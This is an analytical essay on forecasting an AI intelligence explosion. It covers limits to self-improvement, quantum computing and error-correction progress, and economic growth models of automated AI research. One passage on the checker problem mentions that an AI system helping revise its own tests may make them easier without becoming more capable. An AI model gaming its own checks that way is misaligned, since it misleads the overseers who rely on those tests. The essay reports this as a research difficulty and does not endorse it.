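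These results assume that each generation of models only imitates the last. Suppose instead that a model gets 70 percent of its answers right, and a checker removes four-fifths of the wrong answers and none of the right ones before the next model is trained on them. Of every 100 answers, 70 right ones and 6 wrong ones remain, so a model that imitates the remaining answers perfectly scores 92 percent. Repeating the process raises the score to 98 percent. If the checker removes answers at random, the score stays at 70 percent however many times the process is repeated.

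The supply of outside information doesn't have to stay large either. In another of the paper's models, each generation mixes the old model's probabilities with a fixed outside source. If the outside share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, only 1 percent of the original error remains after 99 generations, and the error keeps shrinking towards zero. If the shares fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. Zenil and colleagues use this model to correct the stronger claim that the outside share must stay above some minimum.

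They also ran a small experiment with 48 hidden rules, each generating a string of zeros and ones. The learner saw eight digits and then had 14 rounds to work out the rule. When it added its own predictions to the evidence, it ended with 53.8 percent accuracy on later digits, barely better than guessing, and recovered one rule in 48. When it received one true digit per round, chosen at random, it reached 99.0 percent and recovered 42 rules. When it chose to see the digit it was most uncertain about, it recovered all 48. In all three cases, its favoured rule perfectly fitted the evidence it had accepted, so that fit didn't show whether it was learning. The result was almost inevitable, because only two of the three learners received any new information. The experiment illustrates the theory but doesn't test it on anything like a modern AI system.

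Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that systems with proof checkers or experiments don't satisfy the assumptions. A chess program can learn entirely from games against itself because the rules determine who won. A program that rewrites code can time the new version, and one that proposes a theorem can submit its proof to a checker, as OpenAI did with its proof about 3-SAT. The paper's subtitle says that the singularity is not near "without symbolic model synthesis", a term Zenil and colleagues define broadly to cover any system that builds explicit hypotheses, such as programs or equations, and tests them against something independent. They already count Fable and Astra, two systems from frontier developers, as more than purely statistical language models.

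The paper raises the harder problem that the checker may also have to improve. The fixed rules of chess make it possible to test reliably whether a system has improved, but no equally reliable test exists for choosing research questions or designing experiments. An AI system that helps revise its own tests may make them easier without becoming more capable. Using another AI as the judge helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes. This is a practical difficulty, not a theorem, and it may be much less serious for mathematics and programming than for work that depends on judgement.

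Zhang and colleagues propose another limit, the introspection threshold. They conjecture that an AI system can keep improving itself only if it contains a full description of itself that it can simulate and change. The idea is based on John von Neumann's work in the late 1940s on machines that reproduce. He designed a machine that carries its own blueprint, uses it to build a second machine, and gives that machine a copy of the blueprint. He thought that machines below some critical complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves.

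They prove part of this under some strong assumptions. The system must be able to rewrite any part of itself in any way, it must compute every change itself, and nobody outside may supply it with its own code. Such a system needs a complete description of itself, because it can't change one line of its code and reproduce the rest exactly unless it can write out the rest.

AI development doesn't meet the condition about outside help. AI systems can read their own source code from a disk and run experiments on copies of themselves, and training programs adjust billions of numerical settings that no one has read. Zhang and colleagues accept that outside access to the code removes the need for an internal description, but say the system is then no longer autonomous. B doesn't require that kind of autonomy, because it would be enough for AI systems to do most of the research. People have done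 AI research for seventy years without a complete description of their own brains.

Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which language models criticised and revised their own answers. The gains levelled off after a few rounds, and the answers often got worse without outside feedback. These findings fit the theory of closed loops well, but they are weak evidence about systems that can run code or check proofs.

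### From a limit to a probability

Universality and undecidability shouldn't lower anyone's credence in the middle version of B, in which ten years of progress happen within twelve months. Both apply to every program, including the ones that people have already improved, and neither becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up.

Exponential search could lower this probability, but only if three claims are all true. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.95 to the claim that 3-SAT and similar problems have no practical general solution, 0.2 to the claim that improving AI eventually depends on the hard instances of such a problem, and, if it does, 0.2 to the claim that no approximation is good enough. The probability that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 4 percent. If together they would rule out the middle version completely, a credence of 0.20 in that version falls to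 0.19. A sceptic could fairly reply that multiplying middling guesses made the objection look too weak, just as it made Trump's nomination look too unlikely. But even if the right figure is 20 percent, the credence falls only to 0.16.

The lack of a reliable test deserves more weight, because fast progress would make the problem worse. People would have less time to notice that a test had stopped measuring anything useful, so a system could make many bad changes before anyone corrected them. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that this problem would prevent ten years of progress from happening in twelve months, and who hadn't already allowed for it, should lower their credence in such progress from 0.20 to 0.15. Their credence in the weak version should fall by less, since two years of progress in a year leaves more time for checking.

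The work and time that each improvement takes affect the shape of the curve. Harder searches, larger tests and slower experiments increase them, while better algorithms reduce them. Complexity theory doesn't show how quickly they rise in AI research, so a forecaster has to estimate that from what researchers and their machines achieve.

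## Quantum computing as a factor and as a precedent

Quantum computers can do some calculations enormously faster than ordinary computers, so some people expect them to help set off an intelligence explosion. Quantum computing is also a useful precedent because its history shows what it takes for experts to go from thinking a technology is possible to expecting it. By the late 1990s theorists had good reason to think large quantum computers were possible, but Aaronson, who has worked on them for 25 years, began to take predictions of their near arrival seriously only in 2025.

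### What quantum computers speed up

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and describing the state of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes. Measuring the qubits gives only one answer, so the computer can't simply try 2ⁿ answers at once and pick out the right one. The chance of getting each answer is the square of the size of its amplitude. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can cancel out. A good quantum algorithm makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, so that measurement is likely to give the right one. This is easy only if the problem has a suitable structure.

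In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors a number N in roughly (log N)³ steps. For a 2,048-bit number, a common size in encryption, that means about nine billion steps times a constant. Ordinary computers might take billions of years to factor it, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. Quantum computers should also be very good at simulating molecules and materials, which themselves obey quantum mechanics.

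Most searches have no such structure. The best general method for them is an algorithm Lov Grover published in 1996. Suppose one of a million boxes holds a prize. An ordinary computer opens half a million boxes on average to find it. Grover's algorithm starts by giving every box an amplitude of 1/1,000, and each step at first adds about 2/1,000 to the amplitude of the prize box. After about 800 steps, a measurement is almost certain to pick that box.

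Grover's algorithm searches N possibilities in about √N steps. If quantum steps took no more resources than ordinary ones, a computer that can take 2⁶⁰ steps could search 2¹²⁰ possibilities instead of 2⁶⁰, which would raise the largest feasible n in a search of 2ⁿ possibilities from 60 to 120. But quantum steps take far more resources, mainly because of error correction. If each takes as many as a million ordinary steps, the limit is n = 80. If each takes as many as a billion, the limit is back to 60 and the quantum computer has no advantage.

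The algorithm is particularly ill-suited to searching for better AI designs, because it has to test the candidates inside the quantum calculation, and testing an AI design usually means training a model. Even a small language model takes more than 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations to train. Preskill (2025), a leading quantum physicist, hopes that future quantum computers will perform billions or trillions of operations (a trillion is 10¹²).

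Someone may yet find a better quantum algorithm for hard search problems. In the comments under *Quantum computing*, a post from November 2025, Aaronson said he knew of no principle that rules this out. Researchers had found speedups larger than a square root for a few special problems, though some of these shrank back to a square root when classical algorithms improved. For the most general problems he expected only Grover's square-root speedup, and for 3-SAT he could "go either way".

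### Would they help AI?

In *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* (December 2025), Aaronson named simulation and code-breaking as the main known uses. He expected only "modest benefits" for machine learning and optimisation, and thought they would probably take a while to appear in practice. A quantum algorithm has to beat the best ordinary one, and ordinary algorithms keep improving. In 2018, for example, his student Ewin Tang removed the exponential advantage of a well-known quantum algorithm for recommending products by finding an ordinary algorithm for the same task.

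In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* (April 2026), he recalled spending twenty years fighting claims that quantum machine learning was about to revolutionise AI. The case for quantum machine learning is no stronger now, although the hardware has improved a great deal.

Quantum computers are more likely to contribute through simulation. Better models of materials could lead to better chips, which would matter for an intelligence explosion that needs new hardware but not for one driven by software alone. Even in simulation, quantum computers have to compete with methods that run on ordinary computers, including neural networks that learn to approximate quantum systems.

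So far AI has done more for quantum computing than the reverse. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to identify which errors had occurred in a quantum computer, fast enough to keep up with the machine. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (September 2026), Aaronson listed several old problems in quantum complexity theory that people had just solved with AI's help.

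Suppose someone ignores quantum computers and assigns a credence of 0.20 to the middle version of B, ten years of progress in twelve months. They also think there is a 5 percent chance that quantum computers will substantially speed up AI research before 2050, and they would double their credence to 0.40 if that happened. Their overall credence should be 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.21.

### Penrose's proposal

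Some doubts that computers will ever match people also rest on quantum physics. Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human mathematicians can grasp truths that no program could reach. He suggested that brains use physical effects that an undiscovered theory of quantum gravity would explain. His argument requires effects that no computer can simulate at any speed. A quantum computer wouldn't meet that requirement, because an ordinary computer can simulate it, though slowly.

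Nielsen thought Penrose's idea too speculative to justify a near-zero p(A), the probability of human-level machines. But he also distrusted a p(A) of 0.99, partly because intelligence might depend on some unknown physical effect that is extraordinarily hard to engineer, though he considered this unlikely. Someone who would otherwise put p(A) at 0.80 but gives Penrose a 5 percent chance of being right should lower it to 0.76.

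Five percent now looks too high. Mathematical insight was Penrose's main example of something no program could achieve, and by September 2026 Aaronson no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem. AI's success at mathematics doesn't refute Penrose's views on consciousness, but it bears on A, which is a claim about ability.

Penrose also thinks that gravity makes large quantum states collapse by themselves, which could be a problem for quantum computers. When a reader asked whether a large working machine would refute such theories, Aaronson replied that in some versions the collapse would be one more source of error to correct. A working machine would show only that the collapse is too weak to stop it.

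### The threshold theorem

Errors are the main obstacle to building a large quantum computer. On good current machines, an operation on two qubits fails about once in a thousand. A program with 1,000 such operations runs without an error 37 percent of the time, and one with 10,000 almost never does.

Engineers can spread the information in one "logical" qubit over many physical qubits and keep checking them for signs of error. But the extra qubits can fail too, so adding them might cause more errors than it corrects. In the second half of the 1990s, theorists proved that if the error rate of the components is below a critical value, adding more of them can make the logical error rate as low as desired. This result, called the threshold theorem, means that a computation can then run for as long as its users need.

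For the codes in recent experiments, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

(p / p_th)^((d + 1)/2)

where p is the physical error rate, p_th is the threshold and d, the code distance, measures the amount of redundancy. Suppose p is half the threshold. Each time d increases by two, the logical error rate halves. If p is twice the threshold, the logical error rate doubles instead, and a larger code only makes things worse. The number of physical qubits grows only as the square of d, so below the threshold a moderate increase in size brings a huge improvement.

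The theorem assumes that the physical error rate stays below the threshold as the machine grows, and that errors don't affect many qubits at once too often. Mathematicians can't prove that real devices meet these conditions.

This helps explain how Aaronson could trust the theory but still not take quantum computers for granted in *The Singularity Is Far*, written about a decade after the proof. He allowed for the possibility of an unforeseen obstacle.

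### Kalai's doubts

The mathematician Gil Kalai thinks the obstacle to quantum computing is noise. In *The Quantum Computer Puzzle (Expanded Version)*, Kalai (2016) compared an optimistic hypothesis, that engineers can keep noise low in machines of any size, with a pessimistic one, that they can't. He explained his case for pessimism in an April 2026 interview with Yuval Boger, who works for the quantum computing company QuEra.

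Kalai began by looking for kinds of noise that would defeat error correction. Quantum computers rely on entangled qubits, whose states can't be described separately, and he conjectured that entangled qubits always have correlated errors. In a large machine, this would cause bursts of errors in which many qubits fail together. He calls the conjecture speculative.

Kalai later developed an argument that does not assume unusual noise. He and the computer scientist Guy Kindler analysed noisy quantum computers of moderate size, and Kalai concluded that ordinary computers can easily simulate them. Good error correction requires even less noise than outperforming an ordinary computer does, so in his view attempts to reduce the noise "will hit a wall" before error correction works well enough.

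Kalai, to his credit, has said that a noisy machine of moderate size that clearly outperformed ordinary computers would refute his second argument. Google announced such a result in 2019, but Kalai studied the experiment for years and considers it inconclusive. Aaronson wrote in August 2026 that the reality of this "quantum advantage" was no longer an open question. In an interview on longform.social, he complained that Kalai seems to assume that quantum computing is impossible and work backwards to the noise that would make it so. That is a fair reason to give Kalai's conjectures a low prior probability, but only experiments can show whether they are false.

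In about 2008, when Kalai heard that sceptics were worrying an American funding agency, he said the sceptics' theories weren't strong enough to change anyone's prior beliefs, and that the way to find out was to invest and see.

### What the experiments found

The key measurement is how much the logical error rate falls when the code distance increases by two. *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (Google Quantum AI, 2022) reported the first improvement from a larger code, though it was tiny. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reported that a chip named Willow operated clearly below the threshold. In October 2026, Lavasani and colleagues did much better on Helios, Quantinuum's trapped-ion computer.

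| Machine | Logical error rate per round, largest code | Reduction for each step in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022 | 2.914% | 1.04-fold |
| Google Willow, 2024 | 0.143% | 2.14-fold |
| Quantinuum Helios, 2026 | 0.0005% | 12-fold |

Six more twelvefold reductions would lower the Helios error rate from five in a million to about two in a trillion. Helios has 98 physical qubits, and Quantinuum projects that 30,000 could provide 100 logical qubits with about that error rate, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026).

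The projection assumes that no new problems appear at lower error rates, but Google's researchers found one when they ran a simpler code, which corrects only one type of error at a time, at distances up to 29. The improvement stopped at about one error in ten billion rounds. In 5.5 hours, they saw six bursts of errors, each affecting about 30 neighbouring qubits, and couldn't explain them. Kalai's first conjecture predicts bursts, but many ordinary faults would also cause them. An earlier Google chip had a different kind of burst about every ten seconds, and the researchers credit a design change with largely removing it.

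Lavasani and colleagues found no significant correlation between errors more than one round apart. But their lowest error rate comes from three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each, and those 580,000 rounds are far too few to reveal an error floor at one in ten billion. The Helios result is strong evidence against a barrier at present noise levels, but weak evidence about rare bursts of errors.

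The Vanguard USA reports that Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, who wasn't involved, questioned whether the error rates would stay as low in more complex operations. A simple operation between two logical qubits had an error rate of about seven in 100,000, more than ten times the best rate for storage. Much of that gap arises because the operation used a smaller code, which had a storage error rate of about four in 100,000.

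Someone who gave Kalai a 10 percent chance of being right before the Helios experiment should now give him about 1 percent, assuming they think its result was ten times less probable if he is right than if he is wrong.

### How the forecasts moved

Ten years ago Aaronson told people that large quantum computers weren't imminent. In November 2025 he called it a "live possibility" that one would run Shor's algorithm before the 2028 US presidential election. When people asked in December why he had reversed himself, he quoted a friend's paraphrase of the question, "A decade ago you said you were 35. Now you say you're 45," to make the point that ten years had passed.

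His confidence in the theory had hardly changed, but several kinds of hardware had now reached accuracies above 99.9 percent for two-qubit operations, roughly what error correction needs. He had almost stopped wondering whether Kalai might be right. In *Will you heed my warnings NOW?* (April 2026), he reported that hardware experts whose judgement he trusted above his own thought a code-breaking machine should be possible by around 2029. Quantinuum (2026) gives the same year for its own general-purpose machine, though the company has commercial reasons to name an early date.

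According to Physics World, the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break 2,048-bit encryption has also fallen, from tens of millions several years ago to a million in 2025, 100,000 in February 2026 and 10,000 soon afterwards. However, designs with fewer qubits can take longer to run. A commenter on Aaronson's blog noted that the most compact one would take about 117 years to finish.

Other commenters asked why anyone should believe the forecasts when quantum computers had barely factored 21 with Shor's algorithm. Aaronson compared this to asking the Manhattan Project's physicists in 1943 when they would produce a small nuclear explosion. Until error correction works, the size of the numbers being factored is almost no indication of progress, and after that it could grow very quickly. He suggested asking about error rates and thresholds instead, and challenged doubters to name the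 step that would fail. He agreed that the change might look from the outside like the "foom" of the AI debate, though it would be continuous up close.

An event can be worth preparing for even if its probability is below 50 percent. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda argues that people should replace vulnerable encryption even if we probably wouldn't see a code-breaking quantum computer in our lifetimes, because users want much better than even odds of being safe. His argument supports preparing for such a machine, but it shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of how likely one is.

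### What the singularity claim lacks

Nobody has proved a threshold theorem for self-improvement. Chalmers's argument has a similar form. It concludes that machines will go far beyond humans if gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in design ability, but most of the disagreement is about whether that condition holds. The quantum threshold theorem rests on assumptions about noise that are separate from its conclusion, and engineers can test them on small devices.

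The singularity claim also has no agreed test of success. If a quantum computer factors a 2,048-bit number, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors, so neither Kalai nor Aaronson could dispute it. The closest counterpart for an intelligence explosion is a test like the one in the strong version of B, with an outside laboratory and a sealed set of problems.

Of the missing pieces, a measurable threshold is the easiest to imagine. The main candidate is the returns to research, meaning how many times a measure of AI progress doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In simple models, AI progress can keep accelerating itself if this number is above one. A single measurement above one wouldn't be enough, because the returns would have to stay there as the easy discoveries ran out. Similarly, a low error rate on a small quantum chip doesn't show that a large one will work.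 Google could look for problems in advance by running a much longer error-correcting code on the chip it already had, but AI researchers can't measure the returns to research that hasn't been done yet.

Even with these advantages, quantum computing took about thirty years to get from a theorem to credible dates. It is also only one case, and people choose it partly because it is going well. Fusion power had a known threshold too, and physicists spent decades expecting to pass it before they first did so in a laboratory in 2022. A measured value above one for the returns to research would therefore be a good reason to raise p(B|A), but naming a year would also require an estimate of how long each round of improvement takes.

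## Modelling the feedback loop

Nobody has watched human-level machines try to improve themselves, so modellers can't estimate p(B|A), the chance of rapid self-improvement once such machines exist, from past attempts. Instead, they write the feedback loop as an equation. In the model, whether progress speeds up or dies away depends on a few quantities, such as how much harder research gets as a field advances, and people can try to measure these now.

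### One equation, three kinds of growth

Let *A* be some measure of how good AI systems are, for example how much work they do with a given amount of computing. (This quantity is unrelated to Nielsen's event A.) If AI systems do the research, the speed at which *A* rises depends on how large it already is. The simplest equation with this property is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

where the left-hand side is the rate at which *A* rises, *k* is a constant, and the exponent *r* sets the strength of the feedback. When *r* is 1, the growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. When *r* is above 1, each takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, and the curve has a vertical asymptote, as in Roodman's model of the economy. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

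| Exponent *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years | no limit |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 20 years | no limit |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 2 | 0.5 times | just under 2 years | 2 years |

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Something stops the growth first, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that the curve usually bends into an S-shape well before the asymptote. Ord lists several limits that could end the growth, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and the available training data. An explosion might therefore stop far short of the limits of intelligence. But if the ceiling is more than a thousand times higher than the starting point, the third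 column of the table hardly changes, and the difference between 20 years and 5.8 years is large enough to matter.

### Solomonoff's eleven years

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of machine learning, made one of the earliest models of this kind. Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and then AI researchers who run on those computers take over the work. Once the computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years, which is the bottom row of the table with each duration doubled.

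Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) also accounts for the cost of the machines. In his model, the artificial research community grows at a rate equal to yearly spending times the computing power that a dollar buys. Computing power per dollar improves at a rate proportional to the size of the whole research community, human and artificial. He set the constant of proportionality so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years, and a community twice as large would halve it every two years.

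The date of the asymptote depends on the budget. If one year's spending could buy enough machines at the starting price to match the whole human community, the asymptote comes after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it comes after about eleven years, and with a hundredth after about twenty-one and a half. Cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

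Solomonoff thought the middle case was realistic. It assumed spending of $10 million a year on machines that would cost $100 million in total. He warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold, and claimed only that the research community could probably grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years.

The weak point is his assumption that every halving of cost takes the same amount of research. Thorstad's evidence about chip research counts against that assumption, as it did against Bostrom's model.

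### When ideas get harder to find

Economists usually model the rising difficulty of research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

Here *L* is the number of researchers and δ measures how productive they are. The exponent λ accounts for the fact that researchers working at the same time sometimes make the same discovery or get in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a team of fixed size improves *A* at half the original percentage rate once *A* has quadrupled.

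Jones's λ is at most 1, but Solomonoff suspected that machines might exceed that limit. In an afterthought to his paper, he argued that a machine with *n* times the capacity of a scientist would produce far more than *n* times as much science, because its parts could share everything they knew in full detail, while human scientists have to explain themselves in words. Nobody has enough experience with large artificial research teams to know whether he was right.

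With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β, so if ideas get harder to find at all, progress slows down. AI changes this because better software also provides more researchers. If a company has a stock of chips *Z* and each chip does an amount of research work proportional to *A*, then *L* = *ZA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ*Z*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β)

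In a software intelligence explosion, *Z* stays fixed, so this is the equation from the table with *r* = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, so that the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is above one. People can estimate this ratio without knowing λ or β separately, because in a field where research effort and progress have both grown at steady rates, *A* doubles λ/β times for every doubling of effort.

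The ratio shows whether progress accelerates but not how quickly. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the returns are 1.2, *r* is 1.1, and each doubling takes 93 percent as long as the last. If λ is 0.12 and β is 0.1, the returns are also 1.2, but each doubling takes 98.6 percent as long, so the acceleration is barely noticeable.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, generalise the condition by adding up every route through which a 1 percent rise in *A* speeds up further improvement. Acceleration sustains itself whenever the total effect is above 1 percent. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the direct effect is 0.5 percent and the effect through extra AI labour is 0.6 percent, for a total of 1.1 percent. They roughly estimate from engineers' reported speed-ups that the loop is still below its threshold but getting stronger.

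They also warn that the loop might improve only "narrow" abilities. An AI system could become extremely good at optimising training code while making little progress on most other work. If the tests reward those abilities, this would satisfy the weak and middle versions of B, which measure the computing needed for a fixed set of tests. The strong version also requires solving problems that had defeated leading specialists, so narrow improvement wouldn't satisfy it.

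### Estimates of the returns

AI systems haven't yet taken over AI research, so estimates come from periods when people did nearly all of it. The research group Epoch AI argues in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* that software research is the closest stand-in. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast several areas of software progressed with how fast research inputs grew, and estimated the returns at between 1 and 4.

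Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists this range alongside other published estimates. A study of computer chess found 0.83. Two estimates for computer vision are 1.2 and 1.26, and the central estimate for language models is 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. Most of these estimates are above one, but the ranges for chess and vision include values above and below one.

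The estimates aren't independent. Eth and Davidson relied heavily on earlier work by Epoch AI researchers, and so did a follow-up by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who produced the figure for language models, complain that such estimates depend on weak data and badly specified models. They think targeted experiments would be more useful than further attempts to fit models to the same historical data.

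Still, if the returns stayed where recent estimates put them, the effect would be large. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, use central estimates of the returns between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's worth of present progress would take about five weeks. This assumes that the returns don't fall as the easy discoveries run out and that nothing else becomes a bottleneck.

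### Faster than exponential, but no asymptote

In the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ, any growth that is faster than exponential leads to a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. Suppose instead that

d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*

The percentage growth rate is now proportional to log *A*, the number of times *A* has doubled. Successive doublings therefore take times roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times shrink toward zero, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential. But their sum is infinite, because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. *A* therefore grows without limit but doesn't become infinite in a finite time.

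Growth like this could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of colleagues rose, because ideas spread between them. Kurzweil preferred the equation because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

In a smooth equation, *A* log *A* is a very narrow case. Replacing it with *A*^1.001 produces an asymptote, and a small amount of duplication would make growth slower than exponential. Ord would have treated the case as a curiosity if AI systems improved smoothly, but they improve in steps. A company trains a system, the system helps design its successor, and the company then trains the successor.

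Ord calls the time for one trip round this loop the generation time. Suppose it is always six months, and that each generation adds *A*² to *A*. Starting from 1, *A* becomes 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after two and a half years, 3,263,442. The corresponding smooth equation has a vertical asymptote at six months, when the company would just be finishing its first successor. The smooth equation goes wrong because it treats improvements as contributing to further improvements immediately.

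A loop with a fixed generation time can never produce an asymptote, because by any given date the company has completed a finite number of steps, each of which added a finite amount. The same is true if generation times shrink but never fall below some minimum, even one second.

Ord proves that an asymptote requires the generation times to have a finite sum and the gains to have an infinite sum. If the generation times are six months, three months, six weeks and so on, infinitely many generations fit into one year, and adding 1 to *A* in each is enough to produce an asymptote. If they are 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, their sum is infinite and there is no asymptote, however large the gains. Solomonoff's model has an asymptote because faster computers shorten the next round as well as improving its result.

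Real generation times probably can't keep shrinking like that. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Companies might avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving one model after its initial training, or by finding methods that need less training, but nobody knows how far either can go. Some loops are much shorter, such as when an AI system takes only seconds to rewrite the software around it, but Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

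He therefore finds it plausible that progress will go through several phases. It is exponential while people do the research, and its growth rate rises as AI shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, progress is exponential again, at a much higher rate, until it approaches a ceiling and levels off.

### How much growth B needs

None of the three versions of B requires a vertical asymptote, and growth without one can still be enormous. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that rises by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If this pattern continued, the measure would be about 310 times as high after a year, with no asymptote. Progress at a constant ten times its present speed would also satisfy the middle version, which requires ten years of progress in twelve months, even though the shape of the curve would stay the same.

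For the middle version, generation time matters more than the asymptote. Ten years of progress means a 59,049-fold fall in the computing needed for a fixed score. If a generation takes three months, only four fit into the year, and each has to reduce the computing needed almost sixteenfold. If a generation takes one month, each has to reduce it 2.5-fold. With weekly generations, each system has to be only about 24 percent more efficient than the last. Someone who thinks that every important improvement will need a new three-month training run should therefore give the middle version a much lower probability than someone who expects useful improvements every week.

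The middle version could happen even if returns to research are below one. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, returns are 0.83, so progress slows down in the long run. Suppose research effort rises a thousandfold when AI takes over, because the company can run so many AI researchers at once. This assumption isn't outlandish, since Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, while such companies employ thousands. At first, progress runs at about 32 times its usual speed. AI makes ten years' worth of progress in only seven months, though by then ideas have become harder to find and the speed has fallen to about 11 times the usual.

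This initial jump is central to Davidson and Houlden's model, as is the distance between present software and the best possible software. The returns to research determine what happens after the jump. A forecaster who looks only at whether those returns exceed one could miss a large, temporary burst of progress. The seven-month figure, however, assumes that a thousand times as much labour produces a thousand times as much research, with the same number of chips for experiments.

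### Can labour replace computing power?

AI researchers need ideas and they need computing power to test them. In a software intelligence explosion, the supply of ideas could grow enormously while the number of chips stays fixed. The result depends on whether extra thought can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If *K* is the computing power available for research and *L* is labour, and the two have equal weight, research effort is

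(½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose *K* stays at 1 while labour rises from 1.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour | Highest possible effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 2 | 30 | 250,500 | no limit |

Labour can replace computing power without limit when the elasticity is above one. If it is below one, progress has a ceiling, though this may be high enough to allow a considerable burst.

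Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how the condition for sustained acceleration depends on σ. If σ is above one, the usual condition applies and λ must exceed β. If σ is exactly one, labour's share of research reduces its effect, so with equal weights λ/2 must exceed β. If σ is below one, effort eventually stops rising, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as the field advances. A fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

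They estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. σ is the percentage rise in computing per employee when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing. A company that can easily replace labour with computing should respond to such a rise by buying much more computing per employee, while one that can't should keep the ratio about the same.

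The estimated elasticity was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that computing power and labour replace each other easily. Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers might need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, so that research depends on how many of these frontier experiments a company can run. They measured this number by dividing the computing used for research by the computing used to train the company's models. The estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

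The same history can support both answers because computing became much cheaper while models became much larger. Companies bought more computing power as its price fell relative to wages. If researchers need raw computing power, companies seem to have been using it in place of labour. But the cost of a single frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If researchers need experiments at that scale, companies bought more computing just to keep running them as models grew.

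Both estimates are fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one reported ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate from frontier experiments badly wrong. The higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently. They describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar, but falling below one changes an explosion from plausible to implausible under their own conditions.

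Someone who gave a computing bottleneck even odds before seeing these results should still give it roughly even odds. How well researchers can predict a large model's behaviour from experiments on small ones might be a better guide to whether computing will be a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already do this in some cases, even from very small models. Whitfill and Wu's conditions treat this ability as fixed. If AI systems kept improving it, the same chips would provide more and more useful experiments, and computing would limit progress less.

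### Tadepalli's two conditions

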